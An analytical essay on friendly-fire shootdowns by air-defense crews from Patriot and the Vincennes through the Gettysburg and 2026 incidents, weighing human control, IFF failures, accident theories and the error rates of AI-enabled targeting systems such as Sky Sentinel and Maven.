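
Hawley's more basic concern is that reliable supervision of a complex automated system is, in many respects, "an unreasonable performance expectation". He says current weapons occupy a "dangerous middle ground", too automated for people to supervise well and too unreliable to leave alone. If he is right, even a perfectly clear definition would require something many crews cannot do.

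This doubt seems slightly overstated, since Alpha Battery's officers did spare the second F/A-18, though they had more time than the crews farther forward.

### The case that control adds fighting power

Military officers may see controls as a concession to lawyers or diplomats that makes a weapon less effective. The opposing argument is that a controllable weapon contributes more to winning. It has five premises:

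1. A weapon that people cannot control well will sometimes hit friendly forces.
2. Those losses destroy trust in the weapon.
3. Commanders then withdraw its authority to fire.
4. The weapon stops contributing to the fight.
5. Better control beforehand would have cost less than this.

Both Patriot shootdowns support the link between poor human control and friendly losses, but only if control means more than approving a launch, because the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had approved the shot.

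There is also reasonable, though anecdotal, evidence of a loss of trust among pilots who avoided Patriot's radars and crews who stopped believing their displays. However, frequent false alarms had already damaged trust before anyone died.

Senator Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had considered that an adversary might deliberately cause an accident with an autonomous weapon so that allies would withdraw American basing or overflight rights. This is possible, but the 2003 case offers little support for it, because Britain stayed in the coalition after a Patriot missile killed two of its airmen.

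Commanders withdrew Patriot's authority to fire only after the second shootdown. The Vincennes killed far more people, but Admiral Fogarty recommended no change to the rules of engagement.

One likely reason for the difference is who died. The Patriot batteries had shot down aircraft from the coalition air force that controlled their permission to fire. The Vincennes killed foreign civilians, who had no say in how the US Navy used its ships. If this is right, the argument is much stronger for fratricide than for civilian deaths, and a military needs some other reason to protect airliners.

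The evidence is weakest on whether Patriot stopped contributing. No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction on Patriot had no measurable effect on defense against them. The Army kept Patriot in service after the shootdowns and is now adding battalions.

### When control is worth its price

The last premise, that control costs less than losing the weapon, depends on when the attackers arrive. Suppose checks let through a share c of attackers that the weapon would otherwise stop. Let s be the share of all attackers that arrive after the point at which a fratricide might lead commanders to withdraw the weapon. The probability of withdrawal is q₀ without checks and q₁ with them. If the weapon otherwise stops everything, then:

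share stopped without checks = 1 − q₀ × s

share stopped with checks = (1 − c) × (1 − q₁ × s)

The table uses invented probabilities of withdrawal, 60% without checks and 20% with them. The 37.5% in the last row is the earlier estimate for a crew facing eight missiles at once.

| Situation | Arrive after possible withdrawal (s) | Let through by checks (c) | Stopped without checks | Stopped with checks |
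|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks spread over weeks | 50% | 10% | 70% | 81% |
| Most attackers in one early raid, quick checks | 10% | 10% | 94% | 88% |
| The same raid, tracks checked one at a time | 10% | 37.5% | 94% | 61% |

With the quick checks, human control adds fighting power if more than about 24% of the attackers arrive after the point when the weapon might be withdrawn. The military benefits from keeping a weapon that its pilots will tolerate in a long campaign with scattered attacks, but a single massive raid does its damage before lost trust can matter much.

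This measure leaves out the friendly aircraft and crews that checks would save, which are also part of a force's fighting power. By this measure alone, any check that let a missile through in Iraq in 2003 would have been a net loss, because s was zero.

### The case that checks let attackers through, and will not last

One argument against requiring human control is that people cannot keep up with a massed raid, and the timings for ballistic missiles strongly support this.

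Drones add many more targets. CSIS reports that Russia used about 5,300 Shahed-type drones against Ukrainian cities in October 2025, an average of about 170 a day, along with 222 cruise and ballistic missiles. CSIS argues that people cannot process information at the volume and pace that large-scale drone warfare will demand. These drones fly much more slowly than ballistic missiles, so a crew may have minutes to consider any one of them, but the difficulty is mainly how many arrive together.

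This supports fast automatic fire during a raid, but not leaving automatic fire on all day, since the expected raid may never come, as in 2003. A force can get much of the benefit of both approaches if it can tighten control in quiet periods and loosen it quickly when a real raid begins. To do this, crews must always know which mode they are in.

The other claim is that armies under pressure will loosen their checks whatever the policy requires. The Army told its first Patriot crews not to use automatic mode, but crews used it anyway once Scuds arrived in 1991. The directive itself allows waivers in urgent cases.

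In November 2026, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The memorandum mainly concerns slow approvals for buying and fielding equipment, and does not tell a crew when to fire. However, officials who must record every refusal but not every approval that goes wrong have an obvious reason to approve requests.

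Pressure can also lead to tighter control, as it did when Patriot lost its authority to fire while commanders still feared chemical missiles. A force seems to respond most strongly to the kind of loss it suffered last. Tracking both kinds of loss might reduce these swings, and the Senate committee's draft would help by creating a permanent record of failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

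## Checking the corrections against shootdowns since 2020

Since 2020, air defense crews have shot down two airliners and a US Navy fighter, and fighter pilots have apparently shot down four more US jets. Iranian and Russian crews hit the airliners. Neither country was bound by the changes the US military made after 1988 and 2003, so their accidents show whether the same faults occur in other forces. The shootdown by the cruiser USS Gettysburg is a more direct test of those changes because the ship had Aegis, Mode 5 IFF and a data link, and its crew still shot down a jet from their own strike group.

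### A misaligned radar near Tehran

On 8 January 2020, Iran's Revolutionary Guard shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at US forces in Iraq hours earlier and expected retaliation, but it had kept its airspace open to airliners.

The weapon was a Tor-M1, a Russian-made short-range system that carries its radar, missiles and crew on one vehicle. Its computer tracks targets and ranks them by threat, and an operator decides whether to fire. In its final report of March 2021, Iran's civil aviation authority wrote that the crew had moved the vehicle and failed to realign it with north. The error was more than 100 degrees, so an airliner climbing away from the airport seemed to be approaching Tehran from the southwest. The operator tried to report the target to a coordination center,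 but the message did not get through. The rules forbade firing without approval, but the operator fired anyway and launched a second missile about half a minute later.

Plenty of evidence indicated that the aircraft was civilian. Its transponder was working and it was flying a normal departure. By Iran's account, the military had to approve each civilian departure that morning and had approved this one. But an operator can't easily use a list of approved flights to identify an aircraft that the display shows in the wrong place.

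The Tornado shootdown of 2003 also involved a mistake in setting up the battery and a poor link to headquarters. But the Patriot crew's rules allowed it to fire, while the Tor operator broke the rules. Stricter limits on firing authority failed in the Tor case because nothing in the weapon enforced them. A lock that opened only with a code from headquarters would have saved the airliner, but it would also disable the battery whenever communications failed, and an attacker might well cause such a failure.

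Iran investigated its own military after denying for three days that a missile had hit the aircraft. A Canadian government forensic team reported in June 2021 that it had found no evidence of premeditation. It also criticized Iran for not properly explaining the misalignment or the decision to keep the airspace open. The misalignment is a plausible cause, but outsiders have had to rely on Iran's account for much of the explanation.

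### Flight 8243 and an inquiry that does not assign blame

On 25 December 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines Embraer 190 flying from Baku to Grozny, the capital of Chechnya in southern Russia, crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kazakh investigation into Aktau plane crash concludes external objects caused disaster* (2025) reports that something struck the aircraft twice in quick succession as it was about to land at Grozny. Euronews' *Azerbaijan Airlines crash caused by foreign object damage, official report shows* (2025) identifies the weapon as a Pantsir-S1, a Russian short-range air defense system. Michigan Public (2024) reported that an official in Chechnya described fending off a drone attack on the day of the crash.

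The pilot at first suspected a bird strike, according to Meduza's *Kazakhstan releases preliminary report on Azerbaijan Airlines plane crash* (2025). The preliminary report advised airlines to assess the risk of flying where GPS signals drop out. Airliners broadcast a position they get from GPS, so jamming can affect identification as well as navigation. A force that jams GPS to stop drones may lose one of the easiest ways to recognize an airliner.

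Very little is public about why the crew fired. MCAC's *New evidence suggests Russian forces shot down Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243* (2025) describes an anonymous letter and audio recording that an Azerbaijani news outlet published. They allege that the crew fired on orders and had faulty communications equipment, but nobody has verified them. *Moscow and Baku Close the Matter of the AZAL Plane Crash* (2026), from the small news site Vesti.UZ, instead gives the cause as an accidental triggering of air defenses and cites no source. If the letter is right, a second decision maker made the error worse, whereas an accidental firing would mean the fault lay elsewhere.

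Kazakhstan led the inquiry, and Russia and Azerbaijan were also on the commission, according to The Astana Times' *AZAL Plane Crash Investigation Near Aktau Enters Final Stage*. The commission's interim report of December 2025 attributed the damage to what were presumably parts of a warhead, but said the warhead's origin was impossible to establish, OC Media reports in *Kazakhstan’s interim report finds ‘warhead elements’ caused Azerbaijan Airlines crash*. President Vladimir Putin had already acknowledged that fragments of Russian missiles were the likely cause, as BoltFlight's *Kazakhstan Report Confirms Metal Fragment Strike on Azerbaijan Airlines E190* notes.

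In spring 2026 a Kazakh deputy prime minister promised that the final report would explain step by step when the aircraft was hit and why it crashed, according to Report.az's *Kazakhstan completes AZAL plane expert reviews, finalizing technical findings*. Such a report could still leave out why a crew took the aircraft for a target. Russia and Azerbaijan reached a settlement in April that included compensation (Petrova, *Russia and Azerbaijan Agree on Compensation for the AZAL Plane Crash*, 2026). In July the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said every question about the crash was settled, Radio Azattyq reported. The settlement gives both governments less reason to press for an account of the crew's decision.

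### The Gettysburg fires on its own strike group

The loss of the Navy F/A-18 is much better documented. In December 2024, the Gettysburg was the air defense command ship for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. On the evening of 21 December, the Truman's jets carried out the carrier group's first strikes on the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen that had been attacking shipping. The Houthis responded sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected, and the carrier group spent several hours defending itself against cruise missiles and drones, according to Fabey's *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea*.

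Early the next morning, as jets returned to the carrier, the Gettysburg fired SM-2 missiles at two F/A-18s about a minute apart. Its crew had mistaken both jets for Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the two aviators in the first jet, which was serving as a tanker, assumed the missile was chasing a drone until it turned toward them. They ejected just before it hit.

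The second jet had taken fuel from the first shortly before. Its crew saw the explosion, then another missile turning toward them. The pilot switched on the afterburners and asked the weapons officer to wait one more second before ejecting. The missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them, close enough to shake the jet. The Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly jet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

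### Five sources of evidence, all impaired

The Navy released its 152-page investigation, with heavy redactions, in December 2025. The ship had the latest version of Aegis, according to the American Homefront Project (2025), and several ways to recognize a friendly jet. Every one of them had a problem that night or shortly before:

- The IFF equipment failed intermittently. It sometimes displayed old replies or did not display Mode 5 replies at all, and it failed to match replies with tracks from the network through which ships share radar data.
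- The Link 16 data link had been unreliable for weeks and was down for about three hours that evening. The ship also had trouble with the messages in which friendly aircraft report their own position and identity.
- The crew had reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the launches.
- The radar aircraft overhead had problems with its own radar.
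- The ship had taken no part in planning the strike. The plan for the air wing's part in air defense had not received full approval or reached every unit.

Mode 5 was supposed to correct the weaknesses of Mode 4. Its encryption and signal may have worked here, but a reply cannot protect an aircraft if it never appears on the screen. Testers found problems with Aegis's use of Mode 5 in 2013, so the connection between the two was a known weak point, though the 2024 fault may have been different. A Navy officer told TWZ and other reporters that the IFF software problem was not limited to cruisers and existed "across the board".

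The Washington Times (2025) reported that the watch had changed while the jets were returning, and that the new operators had not learned that the IFF system was malfunctioning. Such a fault makes a missing reply much weaker evidence of a missile. In the earlier example, a missing reply was 50 times as common among missiles as among friendly aircraft, because only 2% of friendly aircraft failed to give a valid reply. If the ship's fault hides the replies of 80% of friendly aircraft, a missing reply is only 1.25 times as common among missiles (100 ÷ 80).

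| | What the crew believes | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Odds that the track is hostile before the IFF check | 1 to 10 | 1 to 10 |
| Likelihood ratio of silence | 50 | 1.25 |
| Odds after the IFF check | 5 to 1 | 1 to 8 |

These numbers are invented, but based on them, a one-sentence warning about the fault to the new operators at the change of watch might have done almost as much good as repairing it.

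The crew probably also misjudged the starting odds that an approaching aircraft was hostile. According to Air Force Times, observers on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. If that had been true, anything still flying toward the carrier would have been suspicious whatever the IFF showed. The two jets were labeled "unknown" when they should have been labeled "friendly".

### A ship that rarely trained with its group

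The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown, and had rejoined it three or four days before the incident. A strike group official complained to investigators that their joint exercise at sea had lasted just two days, which left no time to try something else when a procedure failed.

That lack of practice mattered that night. When commanders reassigned jets from the strike to defend the ships, the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, was surprised and called his superiors to raise concerns. His concern was reasonable because the change put more friendly aircraft in the same sky as the drones and missiles his crew was trying to shoot down.

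The captain decided to fire. Press accounts of the redacted report do not establish whether Aegis or a sailor first labeled the jets as missiles, so it is unclear how far this was automation bias. But investigators criticized people up and down the chain of command for relying too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*. That criticism is hard to reconcile with the claim that the Navy teaches crews to doubt their equipment. Although a 1991 manual had warned that IFF might be faulty, the crew in 2024 assumed that their faulty IFF set was working.

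Investigators concluded that the captain's decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. They also found that he had low situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. Fatigue may have contributed. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the causes as poor joint training, a lack of cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when someone is making a mistake. It omits the faulty equipment, so it misleads readers about what went wrong.

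### Nobody ordered a cease-fire

Many people in the strike group could have acted as a second decision maker. The group's lawyer, one of the first to notice the mistake, saw friendly symbols on what the display had earlier shown as a cruise missile. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

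Investigators thought that the admiral commanding the group should have prevented the second shot, and that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the whole incident. The second finding is more convincing. The admiral had only about a minute between the launches to grasp what had happened and get an order through. Preventing the incident would have been much easier for someone who had asked hours earlier whether the IFF was working.

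The second missile seems more likely to have missed than to have been stopped by the crew. The aviators say that its motor burned out and it exploded in the water, and there was a long delay before any cease-fire order. The Washington Times, however, reports that the missile "deactivated" before impact, which might suggest that the crew stopped it.

Since the incident, the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies and has started 15 training initiatives. These address real causes, but there are no public test results showing how much they help. It is also unclear how the Navy dealt with the people involved. Air Force Times and TWZ report that the captain was relieved about a month after the incident, while The Washington Times describes the departure as the end of a standard two-year tour. A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had held people accountable but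 felt no obligation to publish the results.

The public learned of the second missile only later, since Central Command's first statement mentioned one aircraft. Other mistakes have left even less trace because no aircraft was shot down. In February 2024, a German warship in the Red Sea fired at a US MQ-9 drone, and the missiles missed only because of a technical fault in the ship's radar, according to a Business Insider article that Ubirata Online reposted. A count of shootdowns would leave out this misidentification, although the crew made the same kind of error.

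### Kuwait: probably a fighter, not a Patriot

On the morning of 2 March 2026, in the first days of the US war with Iran, three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which many people took to mean ground-launched missiles. Three days later, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) said the general consensus pointed to a Patriot. It used the incident to warn about AI, though it also mentioned a Wall Street Journal report that blamed a fighter jet.

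That report has held up better. Air Data News reports that the Journal and Air & Space Forces Magazine cited people familiar with preliminary findings, who said a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 might have fired three missiles and hit all three jets. Kuwaiti F/A-18s were hunting Iranian drones at the time. Ryan writes in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* that surface-based weapons were no longer the main explanation.

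The physical evidence also suggests, though not decisively, that a fighter fired the missile. A video appears to show one F-15E falling with its rear on fire and both tail fins gone, which would fit a short-range, heat-seeking missile fired from behind. Central Command's statement does not contradict this explanation, because fighters that intercept drones are part of a country's air defenses.

Officials have not publicly confirmed the account. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, September 2026) reported that a Congressional Research Service tally listed the three jets as friendly-fire losses. On 6 December, the Associated Press still attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defenses (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). The F/A-18 account is the most specific so far and probably right, but it rests on anonymous descriptions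 of preliminary findings.

If that account is right, the incident has no bearing on Patriot's software, because a pilot chose to fire, apparently three times, at aircraft much larger and faster than the drones the Kuwaitis were hunting. It isn't publicly known whether the pilot saw the jets, checked their IFF or had instructions from a controller.

### The F-16 and "incorrect targeting"

On 4 December 2026, another US aircraft brought down an Air Force F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. According to Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, Iran had launched drones and missiles at ships and US forces in the area. Central Command's preliminary assessment attributed the pilot's ejection to "incorrect targeting". Slayton says it was unclear whether anything had directly hit the F-16, but an unnamed US official told the Associated Press that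 American forces had fired on it. The pilot was in good condition, and a full investigation was under way.

Central Command has not published what type of aircraft fired, what weapon it used or how its crew identified the target. The case is still a useful comparison because no automated ground or ship system fired. US or allied forces have reportedly brought down five US jets since December 2024, and other aircraft shot down four of them, in two incidents.

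Pilots can misidentify aircraft even at close range. In 1994, two US F-15 pilots flew past a pair of US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing 26 people. So misidentification happens even without an automated battery. But these cases can't show whether pilots make such mistakes more often than missile crews, because nobody has published how many correct decisions each group made.

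On 6 December the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, announced that the department would say "incorrect targeting" instead of "friendly fire" when friendly units engage US or allied forces. The stated reason was that there is nothing friendly about such incidents and that troops deserve "the most accurate terminology" (Cunningham, 2026, *CENTCOM confirms F-16 pilot's forced ejection near Strait of Hormuz*).

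The old term is odd, but the new one is not clearly more accurate. In ordinary English it would also cover shooting down an airliner or bombing the wrong building, which the Pentagon's definition excludes. It also places the error at the moment of targeting, although much of what went wrong on the Gettysburg happened earlier, in maintenance, planning and training. Anyone searching military records for fratricides will now need to use both terms.

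### Are such losses inevitable?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are inherent in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity lets small failures combine in ways that nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Perrow called these accidents "normal" for that reason, even if they are rare. Adding safeguards may not help, because each one makes the system more complex and gives people a reason to relax.

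Other researchers studied organizations that do complex, dangerous work with few accidents. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, examined flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. They credited the carriers' safety to constant training, several people checking the same operation, and letting junior sailors with the relevant knowledge make urgent decisions. On this view, accidents are not inevitable if an organization works hard enough at finding small failures early.

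The Gettysburg belonged to a carrier strike group, the kind of organization that the carrier researchers admired, and both sides could cite the case as support. Several faults in different systems coincided, and the second launch came before anyone had dealt with the first, which resembles the accidents Perrow described. But the crew had been operating with the IFF and Link 16 problems for weeks, so they are hard to call unforeseeable, and the missing habits were the ones that the researchers had praised.

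A numerical example illustrates Perrow's doubts about safeguards. Suppose a ship has five sources of evidence about identity, and each is out of action on 10% of nights. If they fail independently, all five fail together on one night in 100,000 (0.1 to the fifth power). But failures may cluster, because heavy fighting strains equipment and crews at the same time. Suppose each source has a 60% chance of being out on one night in ten, and about a 4.4% chance on the other nights, which still averages 10%. All five then fail together on about one night in 130 (0.1 × 0.6 to the fifth power, or 0.0078). Each source is as reliable on average as before, but the ship loses all five hundreds of times as often.

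This supports Perrow's point that extra safeguards can disappoint, but it also suggests a remedy. A commander can check how many sources are out at once and, when too many are, require stronger evidence before firing or reroute friendly aircraft. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted to a failure of this kind, writing that he had not effectively assessed the "total risk accumulated" in the strike group.

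In *Friendly Fire*, a study of the Black Hawk shootdown, Snook (2000) offers an explanation between the two, which he calls "practical drift". Units that work apart gradually adapt the rules to their own needs, which does no harm until they have to work closely together. This explanation fits the Gettysburg well, since the ship had spent most of the previous weeks away from the jets it was supposed to protect.

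Flight 752 fits Perrow's theory less well. Perrow distinguished between accidents caused by unexpected combinations of failures and accidents that follow predictably from the failure of one part. A radar pointing in the wrong direction is closer to the second kind. Either a routine alignment check or a comparison of the radar's tracks with those of airliners on known routes would probably have caught the error.

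Carrier flight decks may also be a poor model for air defense. A deck crew launches and lands aircraft many times a day and sees its mistakes immediately. An air defense crew rarely fires, and it may never learn that it misidentified an aircraft if it held fire. Flight decks also have accidents. On the same deployment, the Truman lost another F/A-18 when an arresting wire failed on landing, after sailors had reassembled the gear incorrectly.

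These accidents cannot be used to choose between the theories, partly because supporters of either one can explain almost any case. Normal accident theory predicts some losses whatever the Navy does, and defenders of high reliability theory can always reply that the organization that failed was not reliable enough. A better test would compare how often similar crews with different training fire on friendly aircraft in realistic exercises. It seems likely that a long campaign in crowded airspace will always lead to some mistaken shots, but that their number depends a great deal on training and maintenance.

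The investigations also differ too much for a simple comparison:

| Loss | What fired | Who decided | Investigation and public result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 752, January 2020 | Tor-M1 | The operator, without approval | Iran investigated itself; final report in 2021 |
| Gettysburg's F/A-18, December 2024 | SM-2, from an Aegis cruiser | The ship's captain | The US Navy investigated itself; redacted report in 2025 |
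| Flight 8243, December 2024 | Reportedly a Pantsir-S1 | Not publicly established | Kazakhstan, with Russian and Azerbaijani members; interim report in 2025 |
| Three F-15Es, March 2026 | Reportedly a Kuwaiti F/A-18 | Apparently its pilot | Unnamed officials on preliminary findings |
| F-16, December 2026 | Another US aircraft | Not publicly established | Central Command's preliminary assessment |

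The Gettysburg shootdown appears to have had by far the most causes, but the Navy also published by far the most detail about it. An equally thorough inquiry might find as many faults in the Russian battery near Grozny.

One well-documented case shows that Mode 5 and the latest version of Aegis do not prevent fratricide by themselves, but it can't show whether they have made it rarer. According to a chart that Air Force Times describes, the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times by then, and more than 30 US warships took part in the wider campaign. One known shootdown in all that fighting could be a better record than Patriot's two in 11 engagements in 2003, but the 200 figure counts Houthi attacks rather than Navy launches, and the Navy has not published how many of its launches were at friendly aircraft that got away.

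## Judging AI-enabled targeting by the same tests

Engineers wrote the criteria that Patriot uses to classify a track. Many newer systems instead use software that learns to recognize targets from examples, such as labeled images of drones. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes this shift from hand-written rules to training on data, and warns that a criticism of one kind of military AI may not apply to another. It therefore helps to distinguish weapons that recognize airborne targets from software that proposes ground targets to military staff.

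### Gun turrets that recognize drones

Ukraine's Sky Sentinel is a heavy machine gun on a motorized turret, designed to shoot down Russian attack drones. According to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s New AI-Powered Turret—Sky Sentinel—Is Already Shooting Down Russia’s Fastest Drones*, radar data direct the turret's search, and an optical system finds the object. The software has to distinguish a bird from a Shahed drone. It then tracks the drone, calculates its speed and path, allows for wind and aims ahead of it. The operator monitors the system but does not need to keep the drone in the sights. *Sky Sentinel*, a US Army paper (Serowik, 2026), describes the turret as detecting, tracking and engaging targets autonomously, which is close to Patriot's automatic mode.

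Automatic guns are much older than Sky Sentinel. The US Navy's Phalanx, a ship's gun that entered production in 1978, could find, evaluate and fire on targets by itself. Phalanx evaluates a target mainly by how it moves on radar, while Sky Sentinel also uses machine vision to evaluate how it looks.

By early October 2026 Ukraine had at least 12 such turrets in Kyiv and planned eight more for the surrounding region, according to NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026). Vivdych (2026), in *Dozens of Russian drones fell to gun turrets over Kyiv*, reports that the defense ministry credits turrets in a private air defense project with more than 60 targets, although the ministry had earlier given the same figure for all private teams. That figure counts drones destroyed, and there appears to be no public figure for how often a turret aims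 at the wrong object.

The turrets also work in unusually favorable conditions. Russia launched more than 63,000 attack drones in the first nine months of 2026, about 230 a day, and Ukraine closed its airspace to airliners in 2022. Over Iraq in 2003, by contrast, friendly aircraft made about 4,600 flights for each missile engagement. Ukraine sends its own aircraft and interceptor drones against the same attacks, so a turret can have friendly aircraft in view, but its short range limits the danger to them. Beside a busy airport, the same turret with the same software could fire at the wrong aircraft far more often.

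Serowik recommends that the US Army adopt similar weapons. The Marine Corps has chosen the Bullfrog, an AI-aimed machine gun, for its light air defense vehicle. The gun can also track people, according to TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* (2026). The US military is developing autonomous target identification for the Bumblebee V2, a drone that intercepts other drones.

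### Software that proposes ground targets

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to find objects in drone video. It grew into the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines video, satellite images and other intelligence. In the 2026 war with Iran, the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

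Maven does not fire anything, and people still approve the strikes, but it operates on a large scale. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, credited it with supporting strikes on 13,000 targets in 38 days, about 340 a day, according to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*. In 2022, when a US Army headquarters used Maven to find Russian targets for Ukraine, its record was 267 in a day, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Katrina Manson's book on the project.

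Public error rates are few, mostly old, and hard to compare. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* puts the first algorithm's accuracy at about 80% a week after its combat trials began in the Middle East. In an account of Maven's first use in Somalia, Kraus writes that early detections were wrong more than half the time. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars, reports that the first models were less than 30% accurate in new terrain, and sometimes less than 10%. In tests, Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps.

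Some of these figures may differ because "accuracy" can mean different things. Suppose software finds 80 of the 100 vehicles in a video and also labels 120 rocks and shadows as vehicles. It has found 80% of the vehicles, but 60% of its detections are wrong.

The figures also mostly concern classification, such as whether an object is a vehicle. They don't measure how often the software marks a friendly or civilian vehicle as hostile, which matters most for preventing wrongful strikes. The models have very probably improved since, but the public cannot tell by how much. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in Iran. If one in 1,000 of the 13,000 targets had been wrong, there would have been 13 wrongful strikes.

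### What carries over from Patriot and Aegis

| | Patriot and Aegis | AI-aimed turrets | Maven |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a target is recognized | Written criteria in Patriot; largely sailors' judgment in Aegis | Radar data and learned image recognition | Learned recognition in images and other data |
| Time to decide | Seconds to minutes | Seconds | Often longer, but divided among hundreds of targets |
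| Positive sign of a friend | IFF reply | Small friendly drones may carry no transponder | Civilian cars and buildings send no reply |
| What changes its behavior | New software or settings | New software, settings or retraining | New software, data or retraining |
| Public record of wrongful engagements | Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003; no overall rate for Aegis | No rate | No rate |

When enemy targets are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct identifications on the ground, just as they can in the air. Suppose, as an invented example, that one vehicle in 1,000 on a road belongs to the enemy, and that the software flags 80% of enemy vehicles and 1% of all others. For every 1,000 vehicles, it flags on average 0.8 enemy vehicles and about ten harmless ones, so only about 7% of its flags are right. In a test where half the vehicles were hostile, 99% of its flags would be right.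 A buyer who saw only the test result would greatly overestimate how reliable the flags would be on the road.

Learned systems are also brittle. Maven had low accuracy in new terrain, and Serowik lists bad weather as a weakness of Sky Sentinel. Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher quoted by Brookings, explains that a battlefield always varies more than the limited data used to build and check a system. Software trained on too few kinds of friendly aircraft could end up with criteria as broad as Patriot's without its developer choosing them.

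Some evidence also suggests that operators approve targets out of habit. Kraus recounts that one officer using Maven described agreeing with the algorithm in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." This doesn't prove automation bias, because the targets may have been obvious or other people may have checked them. But the experiments on students and pilots suggest that people would behave this way after a long run of correct suggestions.

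A headquarters reviewing ground targets can often give its staff more time for each one by adding reviewers, whereas a Patriot crew has to decide before the missile arrives. At 340 targets a day, a single reviewer working around the clock would have about four minutes for each target, and ten reviewers would have about 40. Hasty approval of fixed ground targets is therefore more often the result of a choice about staffing and pace.

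### What is new

The RAF board could examine Patriot's written criteria and judge them too broad, but investigators examining a learned classifier might find no such criteria. Training adjusts a large set of numbers inside the software, and few people can tell from those numbers why the software labeled one object a drone and another a bird. Investigators could still replay the case, change the object's speed or shape, and see when the label changed. This would partly explain the label, but it might not show how the software would treat a different aircraft.

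Readable rules were only a limited protection, though, since the Army knew about Patriot's classification errors before 2003 and did not fully fix them.

Wood and colleagues mention retraining as a potential advantage of learned systems, because a force could adapt its software as conditions change. The Army took years to correct Patriot, so a fix within days would be valuable. But training the software to spare one kind of aircraft might also make it miss a drone of similar shape, or mislabel something that the old version got right. The crew's experience with the old version would then be a poor guide to the new one.

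Car owners already face a version of this problem. Kahn and colleagues, in their comparison of Patriot and Aegis, describe how Tesla changed its driver-assistance software in two million cars after regulators found that drivers were misusing it. Owners received no training, only a text summary that they could skip. A military can require training for every update, but frequent retraining would be expensive, and commanders would be tempted to waive the requirement.

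The lack of IFF is probably the most serious new problem for ground targets. Unlike an airliner, a school cannot answer a civil IFF query, so staff depend on records of what each building is, and those records can be out of date.

On the first day of the war with Iran, a US strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, mostly students, according to Klare. Breaking Defense attributes the strike to reportedly outdated intelligence, and media reports cited by Al-Monitor said the building had once been part of a military complex. It is unclear whether Maven proposed the school as a target. If the record of the building's use was wrong, better image recognition might not have helped, because the software could have recognized the right building and still misidentified its use. A person who checked the proposal against the same record would have repeated the error.

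### The case that better software would have prevented the shootdowns

Supporters of AI-enabled targeting argue that it would make such mistakes rarer. In several of the shootdowns, people or machines had the correct information, but nobody put it together in time. Software aboard the Vincennes could have compared the airliner's climb, its IFF code and the airline schedule in less than a second, and a frightened crew member's repeated warnings would not have made it more likely to classify the airliner as hostile.

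The argument also applies to the 2003 shootdowns, though less clearly. Software with access to flight plans and other radars' tracks might have identified the Tornado as one of a pair returning to base, even without a working transponder. In the F/A-18 case, the software might have detected that the matching missile reports all came from the same type of radar and requested confirmation from a different kind of sensor.

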